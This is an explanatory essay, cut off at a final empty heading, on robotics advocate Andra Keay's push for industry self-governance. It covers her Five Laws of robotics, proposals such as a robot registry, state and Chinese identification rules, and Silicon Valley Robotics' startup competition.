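# Andra Keay on self-governance and responsible norms in the robotics industry

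## Why Keay wants robotics companies to act before regulators do

Andra Keay is the managing director of Silicon Valley Robotics (SVR), a non-profit association of robotics companies in northern California. Since at least 2016 she has argued that robot makers should adopt ethical norms while they are still designing their products, rather than wait for governments to write the rules. She does not oppose regulation. Her "Five Laws" for robot makers include obeying existing law, and some of her other proposals, such as a public registry of robots, would need government backing.

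Keay came to robotics from the media. Her INKtalks speaker biography, *Andra Keay*, lists a background in film, television and internet technology, and degrees in interaction, communication and human-robot cultural studies. She arrived in Silicon Valley at the end of 2010 looking for a technology to bet on for twenty years, chose robotics, and has run SVR since 2011. This is according to Foley & Lardner's *From Punchline to Platform*, in which Louis Lehot and Vitaly Golomb summarised a talk of hers they hosted in spring 2026. She also co-founded Robohub, a news site for robotics research, and founded Women in Robotics, which has 14 chapters and thousands of members according to *Andra Keay*, her online CV on Bold.pro. She writes a newsletter on robots and startups, and is one of two general chairs of the humanoid robotics conference that IEEE, the engineers' professional body, opens in Santa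 Clara on 6 December 2026.

Keay works for Silicon Valley Robotics, whose mission, according to its *About Us* page, is to support "the innovation and commercialization of robotics technologies". She is therefore asking robot makers for restraint while also helping them sell robots. She knows the founders and can get them to listen, but she also has a reason to prefer norms that companies will accept.

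### What a cluster association can and cannot do

SVR is the association for the Bay Area's robotics cluster, the regional concentration of robotics companies, investors, laboratories and suppliers. Its US tax status is 501(c)(6), the category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Arm, the chip designer, has described Keay as SVR's founder, but SVR credits a network of local companies with launching it in 2010.

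SVR offers member startups a lending library of robot arms and sensors, prototyping facilities, coworking space and introductions to investors. Larger members get a job board, directory pages and networking events. SVR also keeps a database that matches startups raising money with investors. Keay says in *Robot familiars, is AI or UI the next frontier?*, a May 2026 issue of her newsletter, that some of these investors write cheques of up to $50 million.

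SVR has much less power to compel anyone. Membership is open to organisations and consultants who work directly in robotics and "support the aims of the organization", and the membership terms mention no code of conduct, audit or penalty. A company that dislikes a norm can ignore it, leave, or never join, and still sell robots. Keay also could not impose a code on members by herself. SVR's board sets strategy, and the Association for Manufacturing Technology, a national trade body, has held a veto as a sponsoring member since a merger in 2023. Her influence relies on what companies want, chiefly money, customers and publicity, as do SVR's startup competition and awards.

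The Bay Area robotics cluster has also grown much larger since Keay began organizing it. Thirty companies came to her first Silicon Valley Robotics (SVR) gathering, Lehot and Golomb report, and mapping the rest of the local field brought her count to sixty. There was no venture industry for robotics then, and investors told her that hardware was too hard. By 2015 she was tracking about $1 billion a year of venture investment in robotics worldwide, which she now thinks was half the true figure. In SVR's *Response to NIST RFI 2019-08818*, a 2019 submission to the US government's standards agency, she put the number of Bay Area robotics companies at more than 600, and SVR has since claimed more than 1,000 startups. These counts don't measure quite the same thing, but they show clear growth. One well-connected person can plausibly talk to sixty founders, but informal persuasion probably reaches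 a much smaller share of a thousand, many of whom have never been to an SVR event.

### Self-governance, standards and regulation

Self-governance means that an industry sets and applies rules for its own conduct without a law compelling it to. Regulation means rules that a public authority makes and can enforce, for example by fining a company or refusing it a permit. A technical standard falls between the two. It is a published specification that experts have agreed on, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

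Factory robots show how industry groups, standards and law work together. The main safety standards for these robots, R15.06 in the United States and ISO 10218 internationally, call for inherently safe design, protective measures and a risk assessment. According to *On Robots Killing People*, published on Schneier on Security, the Robotic Industries Association, an industry group, has been instrumental in developing such standards since its founding in 1974. But the group began this work after the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 had already brought workplace machine safety under federal law.

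A voluntary standard can become binding, most simply through a contract. If a carmaker writes R15.06 into its purchase terms, a supplier who ignores the standard is in breach. European law works less directly. If a manufacturer follows an officially recognised standard, its machine is legally presumed to meet the corresponding safety requirements, while a manufacturer that departs from the standard has to prove safety some other way. The standard is still optional, but few companies want the extra burden. The law article *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* describes the EU's machinery regulation as an entry point for over a thousand technical standards that act as "soft or even hard law".

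Permits are a more direct way for regulators to make companies meet standards. In August 2026, the supervisors of San Mateo County, on the San Francisco Peninsula, unanimously approved a resolution on commercial humanoid robots (those with a roughly human body), ABC7 News' *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) reported. The resolution directed county staff to draft an ordinance that would require companies to pay for a permit before putting humanoids to work. Under supervisor Ray Mueller's proposal, applicants would have to show that their robots meet disability-access and sanitation standards, have emergency kill switches and have no active recalls, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots* (2026).

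There is no safety standard specifically for humanoids yet. Industrial robots often keep people safe by stopping when someone comes close, which is of little use for a machine designed to move around and touch things. A standard for robots that must balance actively, ISO 25785-1, is in development, and Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* lists employees of two humanoid makers, Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics, among the leaders of the American delegation. This is close to what Keay wants, which is for companies to help write the rules before a legislature does, but it is late by her measure because the robots are already on sale.

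### The case for going first

In a podcast interview highlighted in O'Reilly's *Andra Keay on robots crossing the chasm*, Keay said she had been following the groups that work on robot ethics, law and standards. She found them valuable but "often acting after the fact". She compared robotics to the car, which took thirty years to reshape cities, jobs and law. She thought robotics was at the start of a similar spread, when people could still influence it.

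Keay did not name a law or standard that had come too late, but examples are easy to find. San Francisco limited delivery robots only after tests on its pavements had become common, and its limits were severe. According to RetailWire's *San Francisco limits robots on its sidewalks*, the city allowed up to three robots per company and nine in total, only in industrial areas, with a human monitor at all times and a top speed of three miles an hour. An earlier draft would have banned the robots entirely. In May 2026 a humanoid robot called Stewie reportedly flew from Las Vegas to Dallas in a seat its owner had bought, and within days Southwest Airlines had barred human-like and animal-like robots from its planes, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026).

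San Mateo County is a partial exception because its resolution describes setting up a framework in advance. But in KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* (2026), a representative of the local labour council said she was already seeing pilots in home cleaning, manufacturing and warehouse work. The record therefore mostly supports Keay on timing.

If rules tend to come late, the designer has the earliest chance to prevent harm. Keay told O'Reilly that design "operates ahead of time". According to O'Reilly's summary of her keynote *Making good robots* (Keay, 2017), she said the people who build a robot are responsible for considering its social effects. She still takes this position in one of the talks she currently offers, with the message "Robot design decisions are ethical decisions" (Keay, *Speaker*).

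In her May 2026 newsletter, for example, Keay praised a companion robot with a body that is an abstract mixture of dog, bear and owl, from Colin Angle, the former head of iRobot. People expect a robot that closely resembles something familiar to behave like it. They expect less of one that resembles nothing in particular, so they are more pleased with what it does. The designer decides what the robot will resemble long before an inspector sees it. This part of the argument seems sound for both imitative and original products, but it shows only that designers can act early, not that they will.

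Keay expects companies to act before regulators do partly because of reputation. In Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* (2023), she predicted that successful companies would be proactive about complying with the law in each place they operate, because the alternative was a stream of court cases and insurance claims "badly impacting the reputation of all robotics companies". She offered no example, but the claim is plausible, since a buyer who reads that a robot has injured someone may well think worse of robots in general. However, if the whole industry's reputation suffers, a careless company bears only part of the harm it causes, and a careful one gets only part of the benefit of its care. This is a good reason to have an association like SVR, but also a reason to doubt that each member will behave well unprompted.

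Keay's broadest claim is historical, and it has the least evidence behind it. In *AI Ethics*, an essay on Arm's company blog, Keay (2020) wrote that each new industry moves forward when companies "proactively address issues" of reliability, interoperability, accountability and quality. She based this on her own experience of studying waves of innovation, and cited no industry, date or comparison with industries where companies had waited. Design World's *Robotics Handbook 2025* (2025) makes a similar but narrower claim, that companies which consider standards early will have an easier time scaling up. This is trade advice and also comes without data.

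Alan Winfield, a robotics professor in Bristol, gives a more specific account of the history than Keay does, and only partly agrees with her. He helped draft the British principles from which she adapted her Five Laws. In *Ethics is the new quality*, he writes that "Quality cannot be 'inspected in', and nor can ethics", which is very close to her view of design. But he attributes manufacturers' turn to quality in the 1970s to competitive pressure. He argues that the biggest AI companies face no such pressure, so regulation is "both necessary and inevitable".

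Robotics may be different because it has a good deal of competition. Lehot and Golomb cite a count of 121 humanoid companies worldwide. But competition could reward either the company with the safest robot or the one that ships first, and Keay's history gives no way to tell which.

Keay opposes rushing to ship first regardless of the consequences. In 2020 she wrote that the entrepreneur who "moves fast and breaks things" does no one any good and almost certainly builds nothing that lasts. In her current talk for startup founders, however, she promises to explain "why speed-to-pilot beats perfection". These positions are compatible if a pilot is a small, supervised trial from which a company learns. Lehot and Golomb report that she treats early humanoid deployments in roughly that way, as discovery. But a pilot can put a moving machine among people who did not volunteer for an experiment,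 and her description of the talk includes no test for when a robot is ready for that.

### Ethics documents and public rules

Keay is as impatient with ethics statements as with slow regulators. When several large technology companies were setting up a partnership on AI ethics in 2016, her entire comment on Robohub was "if the big guys are doing it it must be good, right?", which reads as irony. In the 2020 essay, she wrote that most published papers and policies state their principles and occasionally the reasons for them, but don't require anyone to act, so they can look like "corporate theater".

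Keay's evidence was a study by the consultancy PwC of 59 AI ethics documents. More than three quarters of them mentioned accountability, but she read this as the accountability of robots or AI systems, never of the principles themselves. She wanted every such document to include calls to action and a way to measure whether the actions had worked. She told Arm's readers that the company's own manifesto on trust in AI did better than most because it had calls to action, but she asked what metrics would show the results. In 2023 she was blunter and called most of the guides she had surveyed "ethical hand wringing", because they left out who would be responsible and how to make progress. PwC's count supports her description of what the documents contain, but it is her own judgement, and a reasonable one, that documents without metrics achieve nothing.

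Keay still doesn't think companies should be left alone. In the O'Reilly interview she warned how easy it is for people to do something "because it's new and it's unregulated", citing 3-D-printed weapons and the uneducated use of drones. Her 2019 submission listed 17 areas of concern, including the lack of any process for testing, auditing and registering robots, or for the public to contest what a robot does. It ended with an offer to work with the government's standards agency on these concerns.

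Her recent statements fit that position, although her two latest interviews are public mainly as other people's summaries. She spoke with Gary Bolles on the 9 July 2025 episode of Singularity University's *Possible Futures Podcast*. Singularity University's written summary, *Andra Keay on the New Rules for Life with Autonomous Machines*, includes the takeaway that "guardrails are essential for the safe deployment of robots", but does not specify whether companies or governments should put them up. The spring 2026 talk that Lehot and Golomb summarised was mostly about investment, but in it Keay dismissed predictions of ten billion humanoids by 2040 and thought 500,000 by 2035 a more realistic ceiling. If she is right, companies have some years to settle their norms before humanoids are common.

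Keay's clearest current statement in her own words is in her list of talks, where she describes real robots as governed by "product liability, user expectations, venture capital timelines, and infrastructure constraints". The list includes both law and the market. The robot ethicist Kate Darling, by contrast, looks first to government. In Nextgov's *Robotics ethicist calls for stronger US guardrails as automation accelerates* (2026), she calls for regulation that supports workers and advises individuals to get involved in politics.

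## Keay's five rules and the measures meant to enforce them

Keay adapted her Five Laws from the EPSRC Principles of Robotics, which a group of experts drafted in 2010 at a meeting called by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British funder of research. One of the group, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, recalls that the council had asked only for a discussion, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. As Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, tells it, the organisers feared that the public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) gives the full text, which in brief is:

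1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and should make and run robots within existing law, including privacy law, as far as practicable.
3. Robots are products, and the design process should assure their safety and security.
4. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that a robot is a machine.
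5. Every robot should have a person who is legally responsible for it.

The first three rules corrected the laws of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which were built into his robots and began with one against harming humans. The EPSRC group moved the duties from the robot to the people around it.

SVR published the first adaptation in November 2016, when it launched a Good Robot Design Council. That text, Robohub's *What is good robot design?* (2016), has SVR's byline rather than Keay's. Keay gave a shorter version in a 2020 talk, which she described in Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020), and reworded it in her 2023 Robohub post.

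| Subject | SVR, 2016 | Keay, 2020 | Keay, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | Not designed as weapons | No killer robots | Should not kill |
| Law | Comply with existing law, including privacy | Should (be designed to) obey the law | Should obey the law |
| Quality | Safe, reliable and honest about capabilities | Should (be designed to) be good products | Should be good products |
| Honesty | No exploiting vulnerable users through illusions of emotion or agency | Transparent in operation | Should be truthful |
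| Identity | Possible to find out who is responsible | Identifiable | Identifiable |

The later versions are easier to remember, but they make it less clear who is responsible for following them. In 2020 Keay still included "be designed to" in brackets. By 2023 she had dropped the phrase, so the responsibility seems to fall on the robot itself. The EPSRC group wanted to prevent that reading because a company could use it to blame the robot. Keay's explanations avoid this problem by discussing the accountability of companies. She says she is not suggesting actual laws and does not believe that global rules of behaviour can be hard-coded into robots. She uses the word "laws" because the public already thinks of robots in Asimov's terms.

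The honesty rule changed most in substance. Under the 2016 wording, a companion robot that pretended to be fond of its owner might comply if nobody took advantage of the pretence. Keay's 2020 explanation dropped the word "vulnerable", and in 2023 she wrote simply that robots should not lie, so a company could now break the rule without exploiting anyone. Her examples include a robot that claims to be your friend, and one that doesn't reveal that other people may be listening elsewhere or later.

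### What each rule asks of a company

A manufacturer can follow the weapons rule by not building armed robots and not selling to people who plan to arm them. It can't easily see whether a buyer arms a robot afterwards, so police and prosecutors have to check that. Keay's 2023 explanation therefore applies the rule to everyone, saying that people should not legally be able to weaponize robots, though there may be lawful exclusions for defence forces or first responders. The exclusion for first responders goes further than the EPSRC group did. According to Bryson, the group accepted lethal robots in war but not in policing, because police may kill only in self-defence and a robot has no self to defend.

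Events in San Francisco showed how much depends on that exclusion. California requires police departments to list their military-style equipment and get elected officials to approve its use. In late November 2022, the city's supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. The police said this might mean putting explosives on the robots. A week later, after protests, the supervisors reversed their decision. Associated Press' *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022) reported a unanimous vote to ban the practice "for now", while the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* puts the vote at 8–3. These were probably separate votes at the same meeting. Mission Local reported that eight of the eleven supervisors sent the section on robot force back to a committee, and the unanimous vote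 was on the wider equipment policy. Keay's rule would have allowed either outcome, since both were lawful.

Keay also mentioned, without naming it, a California proposal to fine people who build or modify weaponized robots. Her description fits the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 79* (2023), which would have fined offenders $1,000 to $5,000 and exempted Pentagon contractors and police forces with approval from their elected governing body. The bill failed on 23 May 2023, twelve days after her post. Several robot makers had pledged in 2022 not to weaponize their general-purpose machines, and manufacturers championed a successor bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024). The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024) that it would also stop police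 from using remote-controlled robots to deliver less-lethal force against armed, barricaded suspects. A third attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025), exempted government employees doing their jobs and failed in February 2026.

Keay's rule is unclear on the issue that led to the veto. Its short form forbids killing, but her explanation forbids weaponizing, and a police robot that fires tear gas is weaponized but does not normally kill.

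The rule on obeying the law is simpler to check because courts and regulators already do it. A company has to find out what the law is everywhere its robots go. Supply Chain Dive found that Georgia let delivery robots weigh up to 500 pounds and travel at 4 miles an hour on pavements, while New Hampshire allowed 10 miles an hour but no more than 80 pounds. A 100-pound robot could therefore be legal in Georgia but illegal in New Hampshire at any speed. Privacy is harder because, as Bryson points out, a home robot sees and hears a whole family and may store what it learns in a cloud service that hackers can reach. Keay doesn't say what a company should do where no law applies, which is often the case for a new kind of robot.

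Under the product rule, a robot should be safe and reliable, and should do what its maker claims in the way claimed. Test laboratories can check safety against published standards, and consumer-protection agencies can check the advertising. Keay doesn't specify how reliable a robot must be. A one-in-twenty failure rate is a nuisance in a vacuum cleaner but dangerous in a care robot if each failure means dropping a patient.

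Truthfulness is the hardest rule to check because it depends on what the user believes. A company can disclose when a person is listening or when a robot is advertising something, and a tester can ask users what they understood. Some roboticists object that certain robots have to deceive people, for instance to make a depressed person feel less lonely. Bryson answers that this is an empirical claim they would have to prove, since people become attached to fictional characters without being deceived. This answer seems good for most adults but weaker for someone with dementia, who may not remember the disclosure. Keay doesn't discuss such cases.

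Under the identity rule, anyone who meets a robot, even on a pavement, should be able to find out who owns or operates it. A company could paint numbers on its robots right away, but the numbers would be of little use until someone kept a register of who owns or operates each robot.

### Five measures, and who would have to act

Keay proposed five practical measures in 2020 and repeated them in 2023: a robot registry, algorithmic transparency, independent ethical review boards, robot ombudspeople, and rewards for good robots. She said they could work at a regional, national or global level, and SVR was preparing them as policy suggestions for the incoming White House administration. She doesn't say in her list who should carry out each measure.

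An association can give out the rewards by itself. SVR gave its first Good Robot awards in December 2020. Keay argues for awards and case studies because they are faster than standards and certification schemes, which take a long time to do properly.

A company acting alone can start on algorithmic transparency by publishing a model card, a short document that describes what an AI model is for, how it was tested and where it fails. Keay pairs model cards with testing benchmarks, which several companies or an association need to agree on, because otherwise each company can choose tests that its own robot passes. A government would be needed only to make publication compulsory.

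Keay explains review boards only with the phrase "as in biotech industry". A company could appoint outsiders to review a product before launch, or SVR could run one board for many startups. But a company can overrule a board it set up. In American medical research, review boards have power because federal rules require their approval for many studies on people. Robot review boards would need similar backing from government, or from investors who refused to fund a company without the board's approval.

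In her 2020 essay for Arm, Keay called for a global network of ombudspeople who would hear complaints from ordinary people, gather evidence of misuse, and hold people accountable under local regulations. An association could pay someone to collect complaints, but holding anyone accountable takes legal authority. They would liaise between the public and policymakers, and in 2023 Keay added the robotics industry. That addition is sensible because companies hold most of the evidence, but it makes who pays the ombudspeople more important, and Keay doesn't say who would.

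The registry needs all three. Companies have to mark their robots, and an association could run a voluntary database, but only a government can make every operator join. Careless operators are probably the most likely to stay out of a voluntary database.

### A registry after an accident

If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and drives on, under Keay's scheme the pedestrian or a witness reports the number on the robot. The police use it to find the owner or operator and ask for the robot's records. The pedestrian then knows whom to claim against. Without a number, the search could stall at once because, as Keay points out, the robots in a fleet often look identical.

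Washington State already has most of this system. The Washington State Legislature's *Personal Delivery Devices* (2019) requires every delivery robot to carry a unique number and the names and contact details of the operating company and its agent in the state. Each year the company must give the licensing department a list of its robots and pay $50 for each. It must also have at least $100,000 of liability cover and report injuries to local police within 48 hours. If a robot breaks a traffic rule, the ticket is mailed to the agent, and the fine cannot exceed a local parking fine. Such a small fine is a weak deterrent, so the insurance matters much more when someone is seriously injured.

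The list is not open to everyone. The Association of Washington Cities (2019) told its members to file public-disclosure requests for the forms because they contain personal information. Keay's proposal includes access to a database of owners and operators, but she doesn't say who would have it. An injured pedestrian in Washington doesn't need the list to identify the company, since the company's name is on the robot.

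If a hacker was steering the robot, its number still leads investigators to the operator, who may have known nothing about the hack. Keay raises hacking herself and argues that investigators have to know which robot it was before they can ask who was responsible. This is true, but establishing responsibility then depends on access logs and software records, which are usually held by an operator with a motive to blame a hacker. A registry could require operators to preserve the logs after an injury, but Keay's outline doesn't include that requirement.

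Split ownership is a more ordinary problem. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center reports that an Uber Eats delivery robot hit a cyclist in Jersey City in October 2025, causing a concussion and a broken collarbone. Uber Eats ran the delivery service with Avride, a robotics company. In another city the hardware, navigation software and remote operators might come from three firms. Keay would register the "owner and/or operator", who may not have written the faulty code. A registry could also list the software supplier and version, and update the entry whenever the software changes. It would probably be simpler to let the victim claim from the operator, which could then recover the money from its suppliers.

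At least seven other states require identification on delivery robots. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1226. Equipment*, the Texas Transportation Code's *Section 552A.0007. Personal Delivery Device Equipment* (2019) and the Louisiana Legislature's *§210.5. Personal delivery device equipment* require a unique number and the owner's name and contact details. Utah's rule, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, and the New Hampshire General Court's *Special Rules for Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* require the operator's details instead. The Indiana Code's *9-21-11.5-5. Personal Delivery Device Requirements* (2021) requires only a number and some means of identifying the operator. The Maryland Statutes (2022) require visible markings but expressly let the robots run without registration. ITIF's *States Should Learn From China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots*, from a technology-policy think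 tank, found that most states still had no policy on these robots in 2026.

China has come closest to registering humanoids. On 22 May 2026, a standards committee backed by the industry ministry launched a platform that gives each humanoid a 29-character code (Trivium China, *Humanoid robots get ID cards*, 2026). The code identifies the country, company, model and individual robot (Beijing Daily, *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing*, 2026). Within weeks the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots. Companies must file every humanoid sold or used in China, and a repairer who replaces a key part must re-link the code and retest the robot, according to Zhou's Xinhua report *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026).

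Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) notes that the rules containing these "musts" are so far only a group standard, which is voluntary in China, and that mandatory standards are still in development. In August the ministry proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, some of them on safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A passer-by who scans the code learns the manufacturer, model and production date, which helps to trace a defect, but not who owns the robot or was operating it that day, which is Keay's question.

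### The rules applied to NEO

1X opened pre-orders for NEO, its humanoid home robot, in autumn 2025, and The Robot Report gave the price as $20,000. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test with a Wall Street Journal reporter. For complicated chores, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset takes over the robot's body and cameras. The NESS (2025) quoted 1X's website as saying that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that owners could book a "1X Expert" for any chore it hadn't learned. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that remote operation happens only on request.

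Keay's weapons rule raises no difficulty here, but the phrase "by default" raises one under her product rule. If NEO needs an operator for most chores, the phrase is misleading even though 1X discloses the operators. A model card could settle this by giving the share of common chores that NEO finishes without an operator's help.

Under the truthfulness rule, Keay worried about machines that pass for people, but with a remotely operated NEO, a person is controlling what looks like an autonomous machine. The owner who booked the session knows this, but a visiting friend or a child may not. To satisfy the rule, NEO would need an obvious signal, such as a light or a spoken notice, whenever someone is watching through it. The same visitors are the main problem under the legal rule, because the owner's agreement with 1X doesn't show that they consented to being filmed. As for identity, the owner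 is easy to find, but the operator changes between sessions, so 1X would have to record who was in control and when.

Keay's November 2025 newsletter, *1X, K-Scale, Gradient etc. Are humanoids ready for roll out?*, discusses NEO without going through her rules one by one. Its sharpest criticism comes from people she quotes. Serena Ivaldi, a robotics researcher, called remote operation over the internet "a huge privacy threat". Jeremy Fishel thought 1X was "really too early for a product", and Tori Master doubted that the washable fabric cover would survive a cat. Keay herself praised the robot's waterproof hands and soft padding, and asked whether such features were practical in regular use. She also asked, without answering, whether a premature launch would hurt the whole industry or help it by attracting interest and investment.

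### Do the rules add anything to existing law?

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, doubts that most principles of this kind are needed. In *The Robot Century*, Chesterman (2021) argues that calls for accountability and privacy amount to asking companies to obey laws that most countries already have, and that product liability would typically cover safety. He thinks transparency and human control may be exceptions. He wasn't writing about Keay, but his objection applies to her second rule, which only requires compliance with the law, and to most of her third. It is much weaker against the truthfulness and identity rules, or against the weapons rule in a state like California, where three bills on armed robots have failed.

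Bryson saw repeating the law as part of the principles' purpose. The EPSRC group wanted to make clear that robot makers have the same responsibilities as other manufacturers, so that nobody could escape liability by claiming that robots are special. This reminder is modestly useful, especially to founders who have never sold a physical product.

Keay has not answered Chesterman directly, but her demand that principles come with calls to action can serve as a reply. Her five measures are those calls to action, and they go beyond existing law in most places. However, she doesn't say who would be responsible for any of them except the awards, a gap she criticised in other guides. The gap is easiest to fix for the registry, since Washington's law already specifies who keeps the list, what goes in it and what each robot costs to register.

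## How Silicon Valley Robotics can spread norms among startups

The awards are the only one of Keay's five measures that SVR could carry out alone. SVR can also influence startups by choosing which ones it helps. If it chose with safety or honesty in mind, founders would have a reason to follow Keay's rules even though nobody could force them to.

Competition selection affects the most companies. If entrants must explain what their robot does when it loses its network connection, all of them have to think of an answer, including those who lose. A mentor can ask the same question about a prototype while the design is still easy to change. Publicity gives a founder something to show customers, and an association can refuse it to a company that behaves badly. Introductions to investors are probably SVR's strongest influence, because a startup needs money more than it needs an award. Shared workspace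 reaches the fewest companies, but people working nearby see how a robot really behaves, which a judge watching a pitch may not.

### Robot Launch from entry to prize

SVR's startup competition, Robot Launch, eventually combined all of these. SVR and Robohub opened it in February 2014 to startups anywhere in the world that had not yet completed a Series A, usually the first large round of venture investment. *Robot Launch 2014* (Keay, 2014) describes the stages. Startups entered online, with an optional 60-second video. The organisers then picked a top 30, who had to prepare two-minute pitch videos. They also picked a smaller group of finalists, who faced the judges by live video. SVR supplied templates for the pitch slides.

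More than 75 startups from 19 countries entered the competition that year and six reached the final, according to Robohub's *#RobotLaunch global startup competition 2015* (2015). The winner was Leka, a French company whose robotic ball, Moti, helps autistic children learn to regulate their emotions. Leka's chief executive said the judges' feedback had helped the company formalise its project.

By 2018 the entrants were more advanced, and SVR judged them in three divisions. Companies in the youngest division had an idea and a proof of concept or prototype. Those in the oldest could be up to three years old and have raised up to $2.5 million. Robohub's *Robot Launch 2018 in full swing* (2018) pointed entrants to a sample one-page summary for investors and a 13-slide format for the pitch. Keay wants founders to think about ethics at about this stage, because much of the design is still open.

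Most of the judges came from investors and established companies. Robohub's *Robot Launch global robotics startup competition announces top 15 finalists* (2015) named six judges for the 2015 final, and four of them worked for sponsors: iRobot, Siemens, the Australian research agency CSIRO and the law firm WilmerHale. The prizes that year were worth around $100,000, but most were services, and the grand prize was $5,000 in cash or travel.

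In *#RobotLaunch has great prizes for startups*, Keay (2015) reported feedback from the first year's entrants that legal services and coaching from venture capital firms were even more valuable than money. These services could help spread norms, since lawyers and investors are well placed to explain what happens to a company whose robot hurts someone. But the 2014 press release, sUAS News' *Robot Launch 2014*, mentioned legal advice only on forming a company and on intellectual property.

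Later prizes tied the winners more closely to SVR. In 2016 SVR offered the whole shortlist startup membership, introductions to investors and access to its accelerator space. The 2017 winners got access to its accelerator programme and its coworking space in Circuit Launch, a building with more than 30,000 square feet of desks, offices and prototyping facilities. In 2018 ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged robots, won the round held at a robotics conference in Brisbane. It received $3,000, SVR membership and mentoring, according to Robohub's *ANYbotics wins ICRA 2018 Robot Launch competition!* (2018), and an investment fund said it might invest up to $250,000 in the year's overall winner.

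Robohub's *2019 Robot Launch startup competition is open!* (2019) advertised the largest sum, saying finalists might receive "up to $500k in investment offers". That was the most investors might offer, not a prize SVR already held. Applications were due to close on 22 September 2019. SVR doesn't seem to have announced a winner that year or held the competition since, so 2018 is the last year with a known result.

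### What the judges rewarded

The published entry criteria for 2016 concerned technology and business: a company had to be under five years old, have less than $2 million in funding, and have a "great new robotics technology and business model" (Keay, 2016, *Robot Launch 2016 searching for the world's best robotics and AI startups*).

The judges' reasons for choosing winners were similar. In 2015 they picked CleverPet, which makes a dog feeder that teaches dogs games, because it was "a polished company that is poised to serve a big market" (Silicon Valley Robotics, *Where are the previous Robot Launch winners now?*, 2016). In 2016 they chose ViDi Systems, a Swiss maker of inspection software, for its "great early traction, impressive customers, strong team and large market potential" (RoboticsTomorrow, *ViDi Systems wins the Robot Launch 2016 competition*, 2016). Semio, which makes software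 for social robots, won in 2017, when the criteria were an early-stage platform technology with great impact, a large potential market and customers in the near term (Robohub, *Congratulations to Semio, Apellix and Mothership Aeronautics*, 2017).

"Impact" leaves some room for social benefit. The 2014 judges chose Leka partly because Moti could have an immediate effect on autistic children, and one judge said he was looking for people who would use robots "to make a better tomorrow". But safety, privacy and honesty towards users are not among these criteria or reasons, though judges may have asked about them during the pitches. Robot Launch could have spread Keay's norms, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did. ANYbotics joined the 2022 pledge against arming general-purpose robots, but nothing connects that decision to the competition.

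SVR seems to have missed a chance with Semio, which won a year after SVR had published its rule against using an illusion of emotion to exploit vulnerable users. Semio's product was a platform on which other developers build the behaviour of social robots, so a norm built into its software could have reached many robots at once. SVR could have asked how the software lets people know they are dealing with a machine, and entrants could have answered on a fourteenth slide in the pitch with little extra work. Founders would have written whatever they thought the judges wanted, so someone would have had to compare the slide with the prototype. The answer would also have needed to count towards the score, which might not have suited judges who were there to find investments.

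### The design council and the case studies

SVR also said in November 2016 that it had launched the Good Robot Design Council, and Robotics Law Journal's *Robot Design Council Releases New Laws of Robotics* (2016) repeated this a few weeks later. But on its own page about the council, *Good Robot Design Council & Guidelines*, SVR says that it invited design experts in 2016 to create a council, which "will formally launch in early 2017". Further down, SVR says it will announce in 2019 how people can get involved.

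SVR's page lists the council's five rules but no members, meetings or publications. In its 2019 submission to the US government's standards agency, SVR described its part in an IEEE initiative that had produced ethical design principles and a group working on 13 standards. SVR didn't mention the council there, though it would have been natural to do so. Most likely, the council never really became active, and SVR did its work on norms in those years through IEEE.

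SVR published at least one set of case studies, a November 2015 report on four service robotics companies: Fetch Robotics, Fellow Robots, Savioke and Adept. Service robots work in places such as hotels, hospitals and shops. According to RoboticsTomorrow's *Silicon Valley Robotics Releases Service Robotics Case Study* (2015), the aim was to show how robots could "enrich our economy". A year later SVR promised a second report "shortly", on Catalia Health, CleverPet, RobotLab and Simbe, but it is unclear whether it came out.

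SVR used the first report mainly to promote the industry. In Robohub's *Case study shows new roles for robots in todays economy*, the head of Fellow Robots explains that his shop assistant robot helps customers find what they need, which is good for them and for the retailer. A case study could do more to spread norms, because founders probably find a worked example easier to follow than a principle. A shop robot has cameras and moves among customers. If the report had explained what the company did with images of them, and what went wrong in the first month, the next startup could have copied the solution.

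### Membership without an ethics test

SVR could also make good conduct a condition of joining, but it doesn't appear to. According to Silicon Valley Robotics' *Membership*, membership is now free for robotics companies operating in California, "by application or invitation". Silicon Valley Robotics' *Membership Benefits* lists an earlier scale of fees, from $500 for a small startup to $1,850 for a large company. The conditions have changed over the years, but they concern what a company does and where it does business. SVR has a code of conduct for its events, which presumably covers how people behave there and not how they design robots.

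SVR publishes no procedure for expelling or censuring a member. Its bylaws may contain one, but a rule companies have never heard of will not deter them. SVR takes applications, so it can presumably turn a company away, and it would lose no fee by doing so now that membership is free. But it relies on sponsorship from companies and other organisations, and would find a sponsor much harder to censure than a two-person startup. Expulsion would also be a mild punishment, since a company would lose little more than its directory entry, some introductions and invitations to members' events.

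### What the Good Robot awards measured

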